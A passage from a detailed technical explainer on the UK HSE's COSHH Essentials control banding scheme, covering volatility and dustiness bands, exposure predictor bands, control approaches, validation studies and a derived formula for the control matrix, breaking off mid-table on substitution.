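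HSE regards the approximation as acceptable because the scheme is precautionary. Trouton's rule underestimates the heat needed to evaporate water and alcohols, so the formula overestimates their volatility, which is the safer error. For water at 25 °C, it gives a vapour pressure of about 7,000 Pa, while the true figure is about 3,200 Pa, but both are in the medium band.

### Where the volatility rules disagree

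HSE therefore has three ways to judge volatility: the fixed room-temperature cut-offs, the rules that vary with process temperature, and vapour pressure. They don't always give the same result.

Take a liquid that boils at 160 °C in a workshop at 25 °C, HSE's default for room temperature. The fixed cut-offs make it low, because 160 is above 150. The process-temperature rule makes it medium, because the cut-off for low volatility at 25 °C is 5 × 25 + 50 = 175 °C. Vapour pressure also makes it medium:

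ln P = −10.6 × (433/298 − 1) = −4.80, so P = 0.0082 atmospheres, or about 830 Pa.

The mismatch arises because the process-temperature rules give the fixed cut-offs of 50 °C and 150 °C at a room temperature of 20 °C, not 25 °C. The table below compares those rules with the boiling points at which the formula gives 25,000 Pa and 500 Pa.

| Temperature of use | High volatility up to: process-temperature rule | High volatility up to: vapour pressure | Low volatility from: process-temperature rule | Low volatility from: vapour pressure |
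|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 50 °C | 59 °C | 150 °C | 167 °C |
| 25 °C | 60 °C | 64 °C | 175 °C | 174 °C |
| 50 °C | 110 °C | 93 °C | 300 °C | 212 °C |
| 100 °C | 210 °C | 149 °C | 550 °C | 287 °C |

The process-temperature rules and vapour pressure agree closely at 25 °C, but the rules are much more cautious in hotter processes. For example, a liquid that boils at 250 °C and is used at 50 °C counts as medium volatility under the rules, although its vapour pressure is only about 140 Pa, well inside the low band.

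These methods can give different volatility bands even for a common solvent such as acetone, which boils at 56 °C and was used at about 25 °C in the paint plant. The fixed cut-offs put it in the medium band, while the process-temperature rule and the vapour pressure (about 34,000 Pa by the formula) put it in the high band. Lee and colleagues chose medium and noted that acetone was very close to the border. They found that choosing high would have raised the predicted exposure for washing buckets but not for making paint.

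HSE doesn't say which method takes precedence. The booklet advises users to choose the higher volatility if their liquid falls on a line of the graph, and it would be sensible to do the same when the methods conflict.

### From the inputs to EP1 to EP4

The working party assigned each combination of amount and physical property to a band by professional judgement. For solids, the bands in HSE's guide are:

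| Amount of solid | Low dustiness | Medium dustiness | High dustiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grams | EP1 | EP1 | EP2 |
| Kilograms | EP2 | EP3 | EP3 |
| Tonnes | EP2 | EP4 | EP4 |

For liquids, they are:

| Amount of liquid | Low volatility | Medium volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millilitres | EP1 | EP2 | EP2 |
| Litres | EP2 | EP3 | EP3 |
| Cubic metres | EP2 | EP3 | EP4 |

The printer's pigment (kilograms, high dustiness) and the lacquer maker's citox (litres, medium volatility) both come out as EP3.

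Tonnes of a low-dust solid stay in EP2, the same band as kilograms. HSE gives no reason, but it is probably that the band is meant to predict what gets into the air, and adding intact pellets to a heap puts little more dust there. Cement is different because every extra sack contains more fine powder that can escape. Similar reasoning fits low-volatility liquids, which also stop at EP2. Vapour comes off the surface of a liquid, and a tank that holds a thousand times as much as a bucket has far less than a thousand times the surface area.

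Even for dusty materials, exposure rises far more slowly than the amount used. Each band represents roughly ten times the airborne concentration of the band below when general ventilation is the only control. Going from grams to tonnes of a medium-dust solid multiplies the amount by a million but raises the predicted concentration only about a thousandfold, from EP1 to EP4.

In the tables, confusing medium with high dustiness changes the band only for grams, and confusing medium with high volatility changes it only for cubic metres. Calling a medium-dust solid low when handling tonnes of it is a more serious mistake, because it lowers the task by two bands. Dustiness is also the input that users have to judge by eye.

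The bands are broad, so they give only a rough guide to any one liquid. Medium volatility covers a fiftyfold range of vapour pressure. At the paint plant, Lee and colleagues put five solvents in the medium band, with boiling points from 56 °C to 138 °C, and all five were assigned to EP3. For workers making paint, the typical exposure over a shift was 35 ppm for acetone and 0.8 ppm for ethylbenzene, although the plant used more than twice as much ethylbenzene. By HSE's formula, acetone has about 17 times the vapour pressure of ethylbenzene. Lee and colleagues concluded that differences in volatility were a critical reason the predictions fitted some solvents and not others.

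### Sprays, volatile solids and solutions

Some materials don't fit either table. Spraying throws droplets into the air however slowly the liquid evaporates, so volatility understates the exposure. The same is true of printing, electroplating that gives off gas, fast-moving machinery that flings liquid, and hot vapour that condenses into fume. HSE advises users to count the total amount of the substance in use, because the amount that becomes droplets is hard to estimate. Some of these tasks have their own guidance sheets. For the rest, users should choose a stricter control than the table gives.

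The online tool stopped the assessment for hand-held aerosol cans because their propellant is a gas. HSE's workaround is to ignore the propellant, use the lowest boiling point among the other ingredients, and enter the amount as small, or as medium if the job takes several cans.

A few solids, such as iodine and naphthalene, give off vapour as well as dust. The user assesses them once as a solid and once as a vapour, and follows the stricter result. At room temperature, the vapour assessment will seldom change the result. HSE thinks few solids have a vapour pressure above 500 Pa, and below that level the vapour counts as low volatility, which leads to the same control as low dustiness.

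HSE tells users to assume low volatility for a solid dissolved or dispersed in water, even though water's boiling point would give a medium rating. HSE doesn't give a reason, but mainly the water evaporates, while the hazardous solid stays behind. The assumption applies only once the solid is in the liquid. Tipping the powder into the mixing tank still raises dust, so the user assesses it as a solid for that step.

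### What the exposure band leaves out

HSE tells users to round up when they are unsure of the amount, the dustiness or a borderline volatility, and these cautious choices can add up. *Occupational hygiene risk assessment at light speed*, a study from the biopharmaceutical industry, notes that evaluations typically describe the online tool as highly conservative and prone to overestimate exposure. But the scheme ignores conditions that can make exposure much higher than the band indicates. HSE says it did not intend the scheme as an exposure model.

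Room size is one of these conditions, so a litre of solvent gets the same band in a store cupboard as in an aircraft hangar. Another is how energetically someone handles the material. Pouring powder from shoulder height raises more dust than scooping it gently, but the user has nowhere to record the difference. Only the special advice on sprays takes this kind of difference into account.

Exposure also depends on the area over which a liquid spreads. Tischer's team found that exposures could exceed the prediction when workers spread small amounts of solvent over large surfaces, as they do with adhesives and in carpentry workshops. At the paint plant, Lee and colleagues traced bucket washers' exposure to wet bucket walls, a wet mop and small spills. A few millilitres on a broad surface can evaporate faster than litres in a narrow drum, yet the tables never put the smaller amount in a higher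 band.

The user can't enter existing controls either. The band describes the task with general ventilation, even if the firm already has extraction at the bench. The tables also omit duration, although the online tool made an allowance for work lasting less than 15 minutes a day. Jones and Nicas found that the online tool was not very sensitive to duration or frequency, and doubling the duration changed the recommended control only for certain chemicals.

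Exposure also varies within a single job, depending on where people stand and how they work. Kromhout, a prominent critic of such tools, estimated that measurements over an eight-hour shift could vary from threefold to 4,000-fold. Topping replied that measuring as much as Kromhout wanted would be impossibly expensive, and that the scheme was meant to help small firms, not to replace monitoring. Zalk and Nelson observe that this did not directly address variability. Topping was right about what small firms could afford, but one band can't represent a 4,000-fold spread.

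The number of workers does not affect the exposure predictor band. In COSHH Essentials, exposure means the concentration of a substance in the air that one worker breathes, whereas the deployment reach of an AI model counts users or uses. If the printing firm put a second person at the weighing bench, twice as many people would breathe the dust, but the task would stay in EP3. More people might fall ill, and the firm would have more reason to make sure the extraction worked, but each person would need the same air quality as before. Jones and Nicas point out that HSE never specified whether the target concentrations apply to the general air of the room or to the air at the worker's face, but neither reading makes them a count of workers.

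Other control banding tools use more inputs. *Occupational Exposure to Incidental Nanomaterials in Metal Additive Manufacturing* describes one for metal 3D printing that scores dustiness, amount, frequency, duration, the type of task and the controls already in place. It too leaves out the number of workers, in this case because usually only one or two people operate a printer, so counting them would add little information.

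Headcount can still change the concentration indirectly. If ten people in one room each weighed out their own keg of pigment, the air would probably be dustier than if one person did. HSE's booklet would give each of them the same band as someone working alone, because it counts the amount per operation.

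## What the four control approaches are and how much they are assumed to reduce exposure

The four control approaches (CA1 to CA4) are general ventilation, engineering control, containment and specialist advice. For the printing firm's pigment, which is in EP3, HSE expects 1 to 10 mg/m³ of dust in the air with general ventilation alone. HSE assumes that engineering control cuts exposure to a tenth of the level under general ventilation, and containment to a hundredth. It gives no figure for specialist advice.

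In practice a firm follows a guidance sheet for its task. There are about 300 sheets, according to Zalk and Nelson. The sheets share a standard format that covers equipment, maintenance, testing, cleaning, training and supervision, and include a checklist for workers.

### General ventilation (CA1)

CA1, described in sheet 100 of HSE's 1999 pack, means a good standard of general ventilation and good working habits. Open doors and windows are normally enough for a shop or office, but a factory will usually need a fan. The sheet recommends 5 to 15 air changes an hour, where one air change is a volume of fresh air equal to the volume of the room. Where possible, the air should flow past the worker first, then past the work, and then out of the room. Firms may filter dusty air and return it to the room, but the sheet advises against recirculating air that contains vapour.

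Much of the sheet concerns behaviour. Workers should immediately put lids back on containers and deal with spills, and they should never clean up with a dry brush or compressed air. Someone should check the ventilation equipment every week. Routine tasks should not require a respirator.

The baseline for the other approaches varies within the recommended range of air changes. Both 5 and 15 air changes an hour count as CA1, but if a task gives off vapour at a steady rate, 15 leave about a third of the concentration that 5 would leave in the same room.

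### Engineering control (CA2) and containment (CA3)

CA2 removes the substance close to where it escapes, using equipment that ranges from a well-placed extraction hood to a partial enclosure around the work. CA3 encloses the work fully, although HSE accepts that small breaches may occur. One example is a glove box, in which the worker handles material through sealed gloves.

Jones and Nicas summarise the vapour degreasing sheets for CA2 and CA3, which show how the two approaches differ. Sheet 227, for CA2, specifies extraction through slots at the lip of the tank, cooling coils, and a hoist for the metal parts. Sheet 321, for CA3, keeps the coils and the hoist but adds an automatic lid and encloses the area where parts go in and out, with its own extraction. The top of the tank is open to the room under CA2, so the extraction has to catch whatever rises from it, whereas under CA3 most of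 the vapour has no direct route to the worker.

Sheet 206 describes control approach 2 for filling sacks with powder: a ventilated enclosure around the filling point, a floor-level hopper to catch spills, and a way to close the sack before it leaves the enclosure.

### Specialist advice (CA4)

CA4 refers the firm to more specific advice than the scheme can give (sheet 400). This advice may come from another HSE document or from an occupational hygienist. The hygienist might recommend a tighter enclosure, a different chemical or a combination of ordinary measures. Other sheets listed under CA4 cover health checks for asthma, urine tests for isocyanates (chemicals that can cause asthma) and air sampling. These detect exposure or harm but do not reduce either.

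HSE assigns CA4 no reduction factor because the specialist could recommend any control. Nothing in the scheme supports reading CA4 as a thousandfold reduction, although the numbering might lead readers to assume one.

### The predicted concentrations

HSE's 2017 guide gives the concentration expected for each exposure predictor band under the first three approaches.

| Exposure predictor band | CA1: general ventilation | CA2: engineering control | CA3: containment |
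|---|---|---|---|
| **Dust (mg/m³)** | | | |
| EP1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| EP2 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| EP3 | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| EP4 | above 10 | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 |
| **Vapour (ppm)** | | | |
| EP1 | below 5 | below 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| EP2 | 5 to 50 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| EP3 | 50 to 500 | 5 to 50 | 0.5 to 5 |
| EP4 | above 500 | 5 to 500 | 0.5 to 5 |

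Extraction at the weighing bench should reduce the printer's dust from 1–10 to 0.1–1 mg/m³, the target range for hazard group B. The lacquer maker's citox, also in EP3, should fall from 50–500 ppm to 5–50 ppm.

Two ranges in the last row don't fit the pattern. A tenfold cut from more than 500 ppm would leave more than 50 ppm, but the guide gives 5 to 500, which may be a misprint. A hundredfold cut would leave more than 5 ppm, but the guide gives 0.5 to 5, the same as for EP3. HSE doesn't explain this. It may have reasoned that sealed equipment leaks about as much whether it holds litres or cubic metres, but if so, it did not apply the same reasoning to powders.

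A tenfold reduction leaves 10% of the exposure, and a hundredfold reduction leaves 1%. It is much easier to fall short of the hundredfold reduction. If an enclosure stops 95% of the exposure instead of 99%, the worker's exposure is five times the prediction.

These factors connect a hazard group to a piece of equipment. A similar table for AI models would need comparable figures for the effect of each safeguard.

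### Where the numbers came from

The ACTS working party set the concentrations by professional judgement. HSE says they were then checked and refined against published exposure data or, where there were none, through extensive peer review. HSE describes the reduction factors as precautionary in many cases. Independent checks covered some general ventilation and engineering control scenarios, but in 2017 HSE said the validation of containment was still under way, so the hundredfold factor for containment has the least evidence behind it.

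According to Zalk and Nelson, Maidment found it extremely difficult to obtain good measurements for comparison, and the records often suggested that several kinds of control had been in use at once. Topping defended the scheme by saying that experts from the British Occupational Hygiene Society had reviewed it and that nobody had complained that the controls were too strict. Kromhout replied that HSE should have evaluated it properly before releasing it and that expert review could not replace published tests. The absence of complaints is also weak evidence that the controls work, because a firm that never measures its air cannot know that its extraction falls short.

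Other researchers have assumed smaller reductions. Shin and Byeon (2021), in *Review and Improvement of Chemical Hazard Risk Management*, reworked a Korean tool based on COSHH Essentials and assumed that local extraction reduces exposure by a factor of 3 and containment by a factor of 10. They drew on an exposure model by Cherrie and Schneider that multiplies exposure by 0.3 for some forms of local control and by 0.1 for a well-designed, well-maintained one. On that scale, extraction can achieve HSE's tenfold reduction only if the firm installs and maintains it well, both of which HSE asks for in its sheets.

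### The 15-minute rule

If a task took less than 15 minutes a day in total, HSE's online tool lowered the control approach by one level, from CA3 to CA2 or from CA2 to CA1. HSE mentions no reduction for CA4, so a brief task with a group E substance would still need specialist advice. The paper booklet has no rule for short tasks.

One of HSE's two reasons is that ACTS judged the control needed for prolonged work not "reasonably practicable" to the same degree for a very short job. "Reasonably practicable" is a legal test that weighs the cost and trouble of a precaution against the risk it removes. Few firms would build a full enclosure for a task that takes ten minutes a day.

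The other reason is that exposure limits are averages over eight hours, so a short task can be done at a higher exposure. Dropping one level should raise exposure about tenfold. In HSE's example, a worker breathes air at ten times the limit for 30 minutes and has no exposure for the rest of the day. That is equivalent to breathing air at the limit for 300 minutes, which is less than the 480 minutes in an eight-hour shift. At 15 minutes, the equivalent is 150 minutes, or 31% of the daily allowance. The worker would use up the allowance after 48 minutes, about three times the 15-minute cut-off.

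The margin holds only if the worker has no other exposure that day, but the tool assessed one task at a time. If a worker does four different 14-minute jobs, and each leaves the air at ten times the limit because the tool lowered its control, the total of 56 minutes is equivalent to 560 minutes at the limit. That exceeds the daily allowance by 17%. Averaging also hides short peaks. A solvent can cause drowsiness within minutes, even if the air is clean for the rest of the shift.

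### Respirators

HSE treats respirators as a last resort, for when other controls cannot reduce exposure enough. Each type has an assigned protection factor, which is how many times lower the concentration should be inside the mask than in the surrounding air. With a factor of 10, the wearer should breathe a tenth of the concentration in the room.

HSE lists a respirator protection factor for each combination of hazard group, amount, and dustiness or volatility. A small amount of a group A substance needs no respirator. The printer's pigment, a medium amount of a very dusty group B solid, needs one with a factor of 20. For groups D and E, the factors range from 10 to 40, except for large amounts of very dusty or volatile material, which need a factor of 2,000.

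HSE doesn't explain how it chose these numbers, but comparing them with the predicted concentrations suggests that some respirators could replace extraction and others could not. A factor of 20 would cut the printer's exposure under general ventilation from 1–10 to 0.05–0.5 mg/m³, which is within or below the target range for group B. The same amount of an equally dusty group C powder also gets a factor of 20. The wearer could then breathe up to 0.5 mg/m³, five times the top of group C's target range, so the firm would still need to reduce the dust in the air.

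### What German measurements found

Tischer and colleagues at Germany's federal institute for occupational safety published the first large independent test in 2003. They had 958 measurements, 732 for liquids and 226 for solids, mostly from the institute's own field studies over the previous decade. Zalk and Nelson report that over 95% were personal samples, meaning the worker wore the sampler, and that sampling usually lasted one to four hours and matched a specific task. The team used only jobs whose records showed which control was in place, and compared the measurements with the range HSE predicts for each job's exposure band and control.

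Most exposures were within or below the predicted ranges. Jones and Nicas give figures for the two groups of exceptions. When workers used small quantities of medium- or high-volatility liquids, such as varnishes, solvents and adhesives, under general ventilation, 5–22% of samples exceeded the predicted range. When workers handled powders with local extraction, in dyestuffs work and grinding-wheel manufacture, 5–7% did. The powder result applies directly to CA2 and is compatible with a tenfold reduction in exposure that usually, but not always, holds.

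The data came mostly from work with kilograms or litres. The team had very little data for grams, millilitres or tonnes, so its good result is only weak evidence about smaller or larger quantities. The team also avoided statistical tests because it thought the historical records had too many errors and gaps to support them.

### What American measurements found

Jones and Nicas's 2006 results were much less favourable. They used 708 air sample measurements from reports by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, covering 34 sites with vapour degreasers and 22 that filled bags. They worked out which control the scheme would recommend for each chemical and checked whether the measured concentrations exceeded the top of the chemical's target range. Where some control was in place, 139 of 179 degreasing samples (78%) and 76 of 159 bag-filling samples (48%) were above that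 limit.

Those headline figures overstate the scheme's failures, because many of the sites had weaker controls than the scheme would have recommended.

| Operation | Recommended control | Control in place | Samples above the target range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degreasing | Engineering control | Slot extraction | 30 of 38 (79%) |
| Degreasing | Specialist advice | Containment | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Degreasing | Specialist advice | Slot extraction | 105 of 117 (90%) |
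| Bag filling | Engineering control | Slot extraction | 1 of 2 |
| Bag filling | Containment or specialist advice | Slot extraction | 75 of 91 (82%) |

In bag filling, 75 of the 76 excessive samples came from sites that used slot extraction where the scheme recommended containment or specialist advice. Slot extraction was not enough for those powders, as the scheme would have predicted. Only two samples were taken where the recommended engineering control was in use.

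For degreasing, the first two rows are the fairer test. Of their 62 samples, 34 (55%) were excessive, but results differed greatly between slot extraction, which usually failed, and containment, which usually succeeded. The containment samples came from vacuum degreasers, for which the scheme's only output would have been "seek advice", so their success is better evidence for the equipment than for the scheme's choice of it.

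The 30 failures out of 38 are the most damaging result for CA2, but the extraction in those cases may not have met the standard HSE intended. Across both operations, the reports recorded acceptable airflow at the hood in only 4 of 21 cases, though investigators did not always check it. Jones and Nicas also compared samples of any length with a target meant for an eight-hour average, so some of the short samples would have met the target if the worker had no further exposure during the shift.

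Among degreasing samples in the same data for which the scheme recommended engineering control, 98 of the 117 taken without extraction met the target range, compared with 8 of the 38 taken with slot extraction. The tanks without extraction almost certainly had cooling coils, which help, but so did the others. Extraction is unlikely to have made the air so much worse. The tanks probably differed in other ways, and firms may have installed extraction where exposure was already high. Whatever the cause, we can't tell from this comparison how much extraction reduces exposure.

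Jones and Nicas count those 98 samples as errors in the other direction, because firms following the scheme would have bought equipment they did not need. Of all 167 degreasing samples taken without extraction, 102 (61%) met the target range. In bag filling only 3 of 36 did, so the scheme's recommendation of further controls was nearly always right there.

### Why the two studies disagree

Jones and Nicas suggest that the data may have differed, or that German workplaces may have had better health and safety practice than American ones. The studies also used different benchmarks. Tischer's team compared exposures with what HSE predicts for the control in place, while Jones and Nicas compared them with what is acceptable for the chemical. A site with poor equipment for its chemical could therefore count as a success in the first comparison, if HSE's prediction was right, but would count as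 a failure in the second.

The gap is wider because the targets are strict. Two of the degreasing solvents, methylene chloride and perchloroethylene, were in hazard group D, whose range lies below 0.5 ppm. Their American legal limits were 25 and 100 ppm respectively. Only 9% of the controlled samples in each operation exceeded the legal limits, but Jones and Nicas caution against finding this reassuring, because most of the limits for these solvents were about 40 years old.

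On balance, the German study is better evidence for the predicted concentrations, because it matched each exposure to a known control. The American study shows what can happen when firms have extraction that nobody has checked.

### Later studies

Smaller studies have mostly favoured the scheme, but they are weaker evidence for the reduction factors than their conclusions might suggest. Lee and colleagues mention a 2007 study by Hashimoto and others that found good agreement at 12 workplaces of a Japanese petroleum company. A 2009 study of a small American printing plant, *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials*, estimated a less than 5% chance of exceeding exposure limits for isopropanol and acetone under the recommended controls. It couldn't test the containment recommended for methylene chloride because the plant had already replaced that solvent with acetone, which was arguably better than enclosing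 it.

Real workplaces can be hard to match to one of the four approaches, as the paint plant in the later study by Lee and colleagues shows. Workers there mixed paint in closed vessels, then dispensed it in the open with about ten air changes an hour. HSE's predicted range for each solvent would be 0.5–5 ppm under containment and 50–500 ppm under general ventilation. Neither range consistently matched the measurements, probably because the solvents differ so much in volatility.

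Lee and colleagues nevertheless judged that the scheme worked reasonably well. Average exposure to the whole mixture was 25% of the combined limit for workers making paint and 56% for those washing buckets. A bucket washer had a 24% chance of exceeding the limit, or 1.6% after allowing for a respirator with a protection factor of 10. But the scheme recommended specialist advice for both tasks, because toluene may harm an unborn child. The good results reflect the plant's own mix of controls and don't test a tenfold or hundredfold reduction.

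Shin and Byeon used much more data, from 1,164 Korean workplaces. Measured exposure was below the prediction in every band, often far below. For dust in EP3, the typical measurement was about 0.0016 mg/m³, whereas HSE predicts at least 1 mg/m³ under general ventilation. The typical dust measurement was only 40% higher in EP4 than in EP2, although the predicted increase was at least a hundredfold. Measured vapour exposure was lower in EP4 than in EP3.

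This result could reflect a serious problem with the exposure bands or good controls at the sites. The study can't separate the two, because it had no information on the controls at each site and assumed general ventilation throughout. It also assumed that every solid was very dusty. All the substances were highly toxic and had binding legal limits, so many of the sites probably had extraction or enclosures, and the strongest controls may well have been where the amounts were largest. That would lower the measurements and shrink the differences between bands. The study does strengthen the evidence that the scheme overestimates exposure at regulated workplaces.

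The direct way to test the factors is to measure the air at a task, install the recommended control, and measure again. Jones and Nicas proposed such a study in 2006. Small-business owners and trained hygienists would also apply the scheme separately to see whether they got the same answer. None of the field studies described here did this.

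## How the two sets of bands combine into a control matrix

HSE chooses a control by comparing the concentration it expects during a task with the target range for the substance's hazard group. It starts with general ventilation (CA1) and selects it if the concentration would be within or below the range. If not, HSE applies the same test to engineering control (CA2) and then containment (CA3). If the concentration would be above the range even with containment, HSE recommends specialist advice (CA4).

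The rule therefore selects the weakest control that is strong enough. A firm can do more, but Jones and Nicas point out that, under the scheme, no further control is necessary once the airborne concentration is below the bottom of the target range.

HSE illustrates the rule with a solid in hazard group B, which has a target range of 0.1 to 1 mg/m³. The concentrations below are also in mg/m³.

| Amount and dustiness | Band | With CA1 | With CA2 | With CA3 | Answer |
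|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grams, low or medium | EP1 | 0.01 to 0.1 (below target) | | | CA1 |
| Grams, high | EP2 | 0.1 to 1 (within target) | | | CA1 |
| Kilograms, medium or high | EP3 | 1 to 10 (too high) | 0.1 to 1 (within target) | | CA2 |
| Tonnes, medium or high | EP4 | above 10 (too high) | 1 to 10 (too high) | 0.1 to 1 (within target) | CA3 |

Going from EP1 to EP2 doesn't change the required control, because general ventilation could already handle a tenfold higher concentration. After that, each tenfold rise in the predicted concentration requires one more level of control.

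The predicted ranges for dust are easy to compare with the target ranges because both sets use the same cut-off concentrations. A predicted range either matches the target range or lies wholly above or below it, so the user never has to deal with a partial overlap.

### From concentrations to a lookup table

The working party still had to turn these comparisons into a table that small firms could use without working with concentrations. *Qualitative Risk Characterization and Management of Occupational Hazards*, a 2009 review by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), reproduces the steps from Maidment's 1998 paper. The predicted concentrations of dust fall into six bands, from below 0.001 to above 10 mg/m³. The working party ruled out the highest band for every substance and paired the other five with hazard groups A to E. It then replaced each concentration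 with the matching hazard group and rearranged the table so that users can look up the control from the hazard group and the exposure band.

Russell and colleagues describe the result as a set of flowcharts, with separate ones for dusts and vapours in each of groups A to D. HSE had merged the flowcharts into one matrix by the time it published the booklet in 1999. The numbers in the matrix stand for control approaches.

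| Hazard group | Amount | Low dustiness or volatility | Medium volatility | Medium dustiness | High dustiness or volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| A | Large | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Medium | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | Large | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Small | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | Medium | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | Large | 2 | **4** | 4 | 4 |
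| D | Small | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | Medium | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | Large | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | All | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The two numbers in bold depart from the simple formula below. The matrix has separate columns for medium volatility and medium dustiness because their exposure bands differ. For example, grams of a medium-dustiness solid are in EP1, but millilitres of a medium-volatility liquid are in EP2. Low dustiness shares a column with low volatility, and high dustiness shares one with high volatility.

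### The matrix as addition

The control a task needs depends on how many times the predicted concentration exceeds the acceptable one. HSE's *Principles of good control practice* gives this ratio as the basis of the control approaches. Controls have to perform much better if people might be exposed to 100 times a benchmark than if the exposure might be twice the benchmark.

Since HSE's bands and its controls both go up in tenfold steps, multiplying and dividing concentrations amounts to adding and subtracting steps. Let *g* be 0, 1, 2 or 3 for hazard groups A, B, C and D, and let *i* be the number of the exposure predictor band, from 1 to 4. The control approach is then:

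CA = *i* + *g* − 2

Any result below 1 counts as 1, and any result above 4 counts as 4.

HSE does not publish this formula, but it follows from HSE's figures. For dust, in mg/m³:

1. The top of the range predicted under general ventilation is 10^(*i* − 2). For EP3 that is 10.
2. Each control approach above CA1 divides the concentration by another ten, which leaves 10^(*i* − CA − 1).
3. The top of the target range is 10^(1 − *g*). For group B that is 1.
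4. The control is strong enough if *i* − CA − 1 is no greater than 1 − *g*, which means that CA must be at least *i* + *g* − 2.

For vapour in parts per million (ppm), the tops of the ranges are 5 × 10^(*i* − 1) and 5 × 10^(2 − *g*), which lead to the same formula.

Here are the sums before the limits of 1 and 4 apply:

| Hazard group | EP1 | EP2 | EP3 | EP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
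| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The number is the same along each diagonal of the matrix, so moving up one hazard group offsets moving down one exposure band. The matrix calls for containment for a group B substance in EP4, a group C substance in EP3 and a group D substance in EP2. A sum of −1 means that general ventilation should keep the air a hundred times cleaner than the target range requires. A sum of 4 or 5 means only that containment would not be enough, because specialist advice has no reduction factor.

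Checked against the published matrix cell by cell, the formula reproduces 46 of the 48 numbers for groups A to D. All 24 numbers for groups B and D agree. The exceptions are:

- **Group A, medium amount, high dustiness or volatility.** The matrix has 2 and the formula gives 1.
- **Group C, large amount, medium volatility.** The matrix has 4 and the formula gives 3.

EP4 fits the formula only if we assume that its dust concentration under general ventilation doesn't exceed 100 mg/m³. HSE gives that concentration as "above 10", with no upper limit, but gives 1 to 10 under engineering control. A tenfold reduction would produce the second range only if the first were 10 to 100. If a tonne-scale job produced 300 mg/m³ of dust under general ventilation, containment would leave 3 mg/m³, three times the top of group B's target range.

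Group E doesn't follow the formula. The original pairing put group E with the lowest concentration band, which would make *g* equal to 4. The formula would then give containment for a few grams of a carcinogen in pellet form. HSE requires specialist advice instead, because group E has no target range to compare the prediction with.

### Where HSE's two tables disagree

HSE's 2017 guide prints the published matrix and its own shorter table, derived directly from the selection rule. The guide lists three differences between the derived table and a circular chart that later replaced the matrix. Comparing the derived table with the matrix itself shows two more. In all five cases, the matrix is one level stricter than the derived table.

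| Task | Derived table | Published matrix | Formula | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, litres of a high-volatility liquid | 2 after a footnote, originally 1 | 2 | 1 | Validation tests |
| Group A, kilograms of a high-dust solid | 1 | 2 | 1 | Not listed |
| Group B, cubic metres of a high-volatility liquid | 2 | 3 | 3 | Precaution |
| Group C, cubic metres of a medium-volatility liquid | 3 | 4 | 3 | Precaution |
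| Group C, cubic metres of a high-volatility liquid | 3 | 4 | 4 | Not listed |

The change for litres of a volatile group A liquid has the best support. HSE says later validation tests found that this kind of work needed engineering control, so the measured result replaced the calculated one. The same change for powders has no stated reason. It probably came from merging the flowcharts, which put high dustiness and high volatility in the same column, so that raising the number for liquids also raised it for solids.

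The differences for large amounts of high-volatility liquid have another cause. Maidment's predicted concentrations for EP4, as NIOSH reproduces them, are 50 to 500 ppm under engineering control and 5 to 50 ppm under containment, which fits the tenfold pattern. With those figures, the selection rule gives containment for group B and specialist advice for group C, as in the published matrix. Maidment's own derived table, also in NIOSH's review, instead gives engineering control for group B and containment for group C, which doesn't follow from the predicted concentrations.

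The derived table follows from the lower EP4 concentrations in HSE's current guide, if the guide's "500" ppm is a misprint for "50". But the guide gives no measurements showing that these lower concentrations are more realistic than Maidment's. With Maidment's figures, the rule requires containment for group B, the choice HSE calls "precautionary".

Cubic metres of a medium-volatility group C liquid are therefore the only case where HSE chose a stricter control than the regular tenfold pattern calls for. By HSE's own figures, containment would bring the vapour to 0.5 to 5 ppm, group C's target range, but HSE chose specialist advice and gives no reason beyond precaution. It did not add this caution for groups A and B, so it can't simply have moved such liquids from EP3 to EP4.

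HSE's separate table for mixtures with a little of an asthma-causing ingredient departs from the method more clearly. A small amount of a medium-volatility mixture and a medium amount of a low-volatility one are both in EP2, but the table gives engineering control for the first and general ventilation for the second, so its controls can't be calculated from the exposure bands alone.

### The two examples in the booklet

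HSE's 1999 booklet works through the matrix with citox, the lacquer maker's liquid, and colbium, the printing firm's pigment. Both examples use the old risk phrases. Citox carries five, which correspond to these H-statements:

| Risk phrase | H-statement | Hazard group |
|---|---|---|
| R21 harmful in contact with skin | H312 | B |
| R22 harmful if swallowed | H302 | B |
| R36 irritating to eyes | H319 | A |
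| R37 irritating to the respiratory system | H335 | C |
| R38 irritating to skin | H315 | A |

The most serious group applies, so citox is in group C, and the warnings about skin and eyes also put it in group S. The firm uses a medium amount at medium volatility, and the matrix gives containment for that combination. General ventilation (CA1) would leave 50 to 500 ppm, but the target range is 0.5 to 5 ppm. The firm therefore needs a hundredfold reduction, which requires a control two levels above CA1.

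The firm had already suspected that it needed a better way to move citox from the drums to its reactor. Using the guidance sheets on emptying drums and on mixing (306 and 318), it buys a drum pump. Citox is also flammable, which the matrix does not cover, so the firm chooses a pump suitable for flammable liquids. The contained system also reduces the risk of fire. Group S adds two more sheets, on protecting the skin and eyes and on choosing protective equipment.

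Colbium's single risk phrase, R20 (now H332), puts it in group B, and the weighing task is in EP3. For this combination, the matrix gives engineering control, because a tenfold reduction in exposure is enough to reach the target range.

The printer already has an enclosed weighing bench much like the one on the relevant sheet (214). Its safety manager suspects that the extractor is overdue for maintenance, arranges for an engineer to test it, and reminds the staff to switch it on. The firm buys no new equipment. It uses the matrix to find the standard of control the job needs, and the rest of the assessment checks whether the bench meets it.

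### Changing the substance or its form

Russell and colleagues say the scheme prompts users to consider substitution as they work through the steps. A firm can look for a less hazardous substance, or a less dusty or less volatile form, and use the matrix to see how far each change would reduce the controls it needs.

| Change | New position | Control approach |
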